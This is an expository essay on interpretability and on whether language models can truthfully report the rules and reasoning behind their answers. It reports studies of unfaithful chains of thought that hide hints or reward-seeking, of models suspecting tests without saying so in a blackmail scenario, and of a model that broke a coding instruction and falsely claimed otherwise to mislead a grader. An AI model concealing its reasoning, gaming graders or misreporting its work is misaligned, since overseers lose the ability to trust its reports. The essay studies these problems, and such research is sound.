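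Interventions can show whether a model uses information contained in its activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite an experiment in which removing information about singular and plural from a model's activations damaged its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. If the model had carried this information without using it, it would have continued to write "the keys to the cabinet are" as before.

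In an experiment described by Queloz and Beckmann, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used an intervention to find an unstated step in a medical judgement. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked what other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, without naming any disease. Inside the model they found activity associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can affect vision. When they suppressed this activity, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fitted a rival diagnosis. The model had apparently been relying on something like the missing premise of an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise unstated.

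The case for the circles in modular addition rests on the same kind of evidence. The trigonometric account predicted that five particular waves would matter and that the rest would not, and either prediction could have failed. Merely finding waves in the network proves little. *Grokking Can Be Steered* adds a useful control by comparing the effect of removing a network's strongest waves with that of removing the same number chosen at random. If the strongest waves mattered no more than the others, both removals should cause similar damage.

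An analyst can also miss a rule by describing the network in the wrong terms. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular *multiplication* seemed to use every wave, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* argues that the disorder came from listing the numbers in their usual order. Suppose that numbers start again at 7, and write each one as a power of 3. Then 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so

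$$2 \times 6 = 3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5,$$

which is 5 in this arithmetic. Adding the powers does the work of multiplying the numbers. Once the analyst lists the numbers by their powers, the network's method looks like the Clock again.

Two descriptions can predict the same result for every intervention. The steps of the Clock, for example, can be written with sines and cosines or with complex numbers, and both versions predict the same damage. Nothing in the network could make one of them right and the other wrong, so the analyst's choice between them is as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The analyst also supplies the concepts, and Budding is right that some mechanisms may make sense only in specialised terms. A researcher needs the idea of a logarithm to describe how the multiplication network works, just as a linguist needs the idea of a hissing sound to describe how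 speakers arrive at "gutches".

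## Whether language models can state the rules they use

Unlike a network that outputs only numbers, a language model has the words to describe a method such as adding by going round circles, so a researcher can ask it how it reached an answer. Sometimes a model can state a rule that it learned only from examples. In other cases it describes a method it did not use, leaves out something that influenced its answer, or endorses a principle that its behaviour does not follow.

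### Rules learned from examples alone

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, assigned code names to five well-known cities and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on facts about their locations. A typical example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no example included its real name, its country, or its distance from anywhere closer than 2,000 kilometres. Each code name appeared in about 5,000 examples.

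The researchers then asked the model which city each code name stood for, without letting it write any reasoning first. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged across ten fine-tuned models. It could also use what it had worked out to choose a common local food from a list. When the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food a probability of 57%.

In another task, the model learned 19 simple functions, each with a meaningless six-letter name. It saw inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6 for the function that divides by 3 and rounds down. For most of the simpler functions, it could then write a correct definition in code and work backwards from an output to an input. It did well even with unusual functions such as $x + 883$, but struggled with some that combined multiplication and addition. Treutlein and colleagues checked whether the model was just guessing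 common formulas by comparing how often it gave each definition for the right name with how often it gave it for other names.

The fine-tuned model might have remembered some examples and worked out the answer only when asked, as the horse dealer's customer might have done with his principle. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned. It failed almost completely to identify the cities, so the fine-tuned models had probably worked them out during training. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning used far more examples.

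Unlike most of Reber's subjects, these models could state the rule when asked, so their knowledge of it was explicit. But the code names probably helped by giving the model something to attach each rule to. When the functions had no names, the model learned a mixture of two functions almost perfectly but often failed to identify the two in a list of options.

A correct definition also does not prove that the model uses it to calculate, because one state could produce the outputs and another the definition. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's decisions and its reports about them depend on the same internal computation, which is the common cause test applied to self-description. If suppressing one state disrupts both the outputs and the definition, the model is describing the rule it uses.

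Models can sometimes describe broader habits as well as functions. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned to behave in particular ways could sometimes describe that behaviour, though not reliably. The paper's method trains models to make such reports, and it also works for kinds of behaviour that were not in the training examples. This makes the reports more useful, but it doesn't settle whether they draw on the model's internal states or on learned associations between certain signs and the descriptions that usually go with them.

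One way to find out is to compare a model's reports about itself with another model's guesses about it, as Nisbett and Bellows did with people. In work by Binder and colleagues (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. But Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than other models' answers did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews these and other experiments and concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed.

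### How Claude explains its addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When researchers at Anthropic asked it how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the model's activity for this version of the question too, and found the same two calculations.

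The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no carrying, and the explanation omits the rough estimate that determines the tens digit.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which describe carrying, but it had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. If this is right, the model's explanation is like that of a speaker who says "you add an s" because she learned it at school.

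Claude describes a correct method of addition, but not the one it used to produce its immediate answer. It could use the method it describes by writing out the sum in columns before answering. Each written digit would then become part of its input, and its account of carrying might be true.

Explanations written before the answer can be false too. The same researchers looked inside Claude for the steps it wrote down while solving problems. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was finding the square root of 64, and they found a matching step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they could find no trace of it. If they suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

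These are a few cases in fairly old models, and the research technique shows only a fraction of what goes on inside them. Finding no trace of the method a model describes is therefore weaker evidence than finding traces of a different one. The addition example is more convincing because the researchers found what the model did instead.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model used a hint, checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or the answer itself hidden in what looked like technical data about the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

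The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not just being brief. Training Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems at first increased the proportion of hints it mentioned, but this levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. For instance, when asked what increases the risk of cancer, a model might see a hint pointing to fish, when the right answer was obesity, and write a long argument for fish. The model had learned something close to a general rule, "choose the answer in the hint", but almost never wrote it down.

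Later models seem to acknowledge hints more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The highest rate was for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

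R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier one. But Young's hints were more explicit, and he counted more kinds of response as acknowledging one, so the score could have risen without any change in the model. Young had also found that three ways of judging the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The newer DeepSeek model scored higher than R1 under the same conditions, which is better evidence of progress.

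The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that gave a user's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that made one answer fit a pattern. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage for how honestly a model reports its reasoning would not show these differences.

None of this shows that the models were unable to mention the hints. Each hint was in the prompt, and the researchers looked for mentions of it in the chain of thought without asking the model about it directly. Young's results suggest that models often leave out things they could have said. In a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Some models probably do suppress the acknowledgement, as Young thinks, but an answer is also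 usually shorter than the reasoning behind it, and people leave things out of their answers for the same reason.

Smith and Miller's objection to Nisbett and Wilson applies here too. A model is given only one version of the question, so it can report that the prompt included the professor's opinion, but it can only predict what it would have answered without it. The experimenters know what it answers without the opinion because they ran that version too.

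### Endorsing a principle and not following it

Developers train language models to reject stereotypes, and the models usually do so when stereotypes come up openly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 some standard tests for stereotyping. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly pointed this out 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

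They then gave eight models a less direct test, modelled on one that psychologists use with people. The model gets a shuffled list of words and two labels, and has to put one label next to each word. In one answer, GPT-4 labelled five of seven sciences "boy" and five of seven arts subjects "girl". An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the formula for the score. For this example it is

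$$\frac{\text{arts labelled girl}}{\text{all labelled girl}} + \frac{\text{sciences labelled boy}}{\text{all labelled boy}} - 1 = \frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 \approx 0.43.$$

A score of 1 means every label follows the stereotype, −1 means every label goes against it, and 0 means no bias. Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one test, GPT-4 put "black" next to all eight unpleasant words and "white" next to all eight pleasant ones. Some newer models did no better. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used the same kind of test on medical topics and found an average score of 0.38, with 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o.

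The word test is weak evidence that a model breaks its own principles. Someone who opposes sexism knows which subjects people associate with boys. If she had to label "physics" either "boy" or "girl", she might use that association because she had no other basis for choosing. Her choice would not commit her to any view about who should study physics.

Bai and colleagues' second test is better because the model has to recommend something. The model first wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. A single recommendation like this could be reasonable, but a consistent tendency over many profiles is hard to reconcile with the principle GPT-4 had endorsed.

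Some models answer very differently when they reason first. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test with 15 of the stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without reasoning.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
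| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. The Claude figures are much better evidence because they compare the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

Apsel and Jones found that reasoning does not weaken all of a model's associations. It did not reduce those of neutral words that tend to appear with positive or negative ones, such as "restore", which often goes with "peace" and "health", and "cause", which often goes with "damage". Reasoning had its largest effect on the well-known stereotype linking race with guilt, and almost none on words for skin tone such as "dark" and "light", which have many other uses.

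This pattern suggests that the models that improved had a principle against stereotyping, and that it affected their answers when they had time to recognise a stereotype but not when they answered quickly. However, a model that recognised the exercise as a test of bias might give the same balanced answers without applying such a principle anywhere else. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether the model had noticed that it was being tested, which the model may not write down.

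### Turning activations into words

In May 2026, Anthropic described a way to look for such unwritten thoughts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to translate activations into ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, works as follows:

1. The researchers run some text through the model they want to study and record its activations $h$ at one word, in one layer.
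2. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Another copy with its later layers removed, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to work out the original activations. Call its attempt $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the attempt as close as possible to the original, by reducing the average value of

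$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2.$$

A description counts as good if it contains enough information to rebuild the activations, so nobody needs to know in advance what they mean. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained both on another model's plain-English summaries of texts. They later tested for a code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

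The descriptions can also be used to change what a model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude had started the next, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and carrots with cheese. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house", so Claude had apparently been planning the rhyme in advance.

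### Suspecting a test without saying so

The researchers then looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, and the test is whether it will blackmail him. In one run it declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

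In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in Claude's responses in each conversation, and counted the conversation as showing awareness of a test if any of the descriptions did. More than 5% of conversations showed awareness on 10 of 16 sets of tests. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude would do damage while programming, 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations with users.

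Nobody can check directly whether Claude suspected a test, so the researchers changed things that should affect its suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the NLA's figure or left it the same in all 11 sets of tests. Strengthening or weakening the activity associated with being tested raised or lowered the figure, as expected. These results make it likely that the descriptions reflect something real, though the percentages depend on arbitrary choices, such as how many points to sample. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than Claude expressed it in writing, because the 50 sampled points usually missed the few sentences where Claude expressed it.

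The descriptions also contain mistakes, such as a mention of a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. General claims about the topic are more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. The patterns may not hold for claims about what a model suspects.

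A suspicion that a test is under way is more like a missing premise than a rule, and an NLA is much better at finding premises because it describes what the model's activations contain at one point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it cannot currently reveal the procedure a model follows. An NLA might report that Claude's activations contained "near 92" and "ends in 5", but researchers would still need to intervene on the activations across many sums to find out whether the same state handles every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

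One experiment involved something close to a rule. Researchers told Claude in a prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the reward appeared in the NLA's descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and adjusted Claude's activations to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the promised reward helped produce the even numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

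### Whose statement it is

When an NLA reports that Claude suspects it is being tested, that description comes from a separate model with training that Claude never had. Claude itself has not stated the suspicion and may deny having any if someone asks. Similarly, a linguist may correctly describe a speaker's rule for forming plurals, but her description does not give the speaker explicit knowledge of the rule.

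The verbaliser began as a copy of the model it describes, so it seems less like an outsider than the linguist does. Starting as a copy probably helps it read the activations, but its words are still not the original model's own report.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard for a model's own report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) summarises it as four conditions:

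- *Accuracy:* the report describes the internal state correctly.
- *Grounding:* the report depends on the state, so that changing the state would change the report.
- *Internality:* the model does not work out its state by reading what it has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation:* the model registers that it is in the state before reporting it, and does not merely translate the state into words.

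An NLA's description can meet the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because the verbaliser just translates a state into words. The fourth condition also seems too strict for explicit knowledge as Dummett defined it. A person who says "herons have feathers" when asked need not first think that she believes it. A model can state its rules if the model itself gives a correct answer that depends on the state in question.

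Lindsey added the activity for a concept to models' activations and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Sometimes they did, and could name the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* later found internal components that affect whether a model reports such a change and where in the text it locates the change. These results are good evidence that some reports depend on internal states, at least when an experimenter has changed those states.

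Other states go unreported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added activity associated with pain to a model. The model's behaviour changed, and the state could still be read from its activations where it formed its answer. After training, the model could name the state without error. Without this training, none of the ways of asking raised the rate of pain reports by more than 2.2 percentage points over matched controls. So a state can affect what a model does and be easy to put into words without the model mentioning it when asked.

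Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking Claude, after a conversation, whether the conversation had been a test. But Claude might put the clues together only when asked, or it might answer dishonestly. An NLA avoids some of this because it receives only the activations at a single point, not the whole conversation, though it could still infer more than they support.

### Principles written for a model

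Developers also write down principles for their models to follow. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic explained the principles it uses to train Claude. The constitution has a few firm rules for especially dangerous cases, but mostly gives reasons. For example, it generally puts not undermining human oversight above Claude's other aims, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026, on the grounds that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

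A model trained on such a text can probably state the text's principles very well, but this is weak evidence that they guide its behavior. Lindsey makes a similar point about a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". It may be repeating a phrase from its training without examining its own construction. In the same way, a model could quote the passage on oversight and then behave badly, or behave well for unrelated reasons.

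Good behaviour on the cases the text discusses does not show that a model has grasped the reason behind a rule either, since it may have learned each case separately. Leibniz's remark about people who have grasped the reason behind a regularity suggests a better test. Suppose a model is working on a server and finds that a monitoring program is slowing it down. If the model has only the rule "never switch off a monitor", it will always refuse to switch the program off. If it is guided by the reason for the rule, it will not switch the program off on its own initiative, but will do so when the people in charge ask it to because they have installed a better one. It should also object to a change that leaves every monitor running but stops anyone from reading the results.

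Researchers could also train two copies of a model on texts that differ in one principle and give both copies tasks that neither text mentions. Højmark and colleagues used nearly the same design to test whether o3 followed its grader. If the copies' answers differ wherever the principle matters and agree elsewhere, the training has affected more than what they can recite.

They would need to do this in situations that the model does not take for tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training exercise in which another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was instructed not to use a kind of shortcut called a macro. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader. A model like this could state the instruction while trying to hide that it had broken it.

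The most direct evidence would come from finding the internal state that is active when a model explains why it should not undermine oversight, and suppressing it while the model works on the server. If the model then switches off the monitor, hides its mistakes and ignores a request to stop, but still writes good code, the principle it can state helps guide its behavior. If it can no longer explain the principle but behaves as before, something else is causing it to leave the monitor on.
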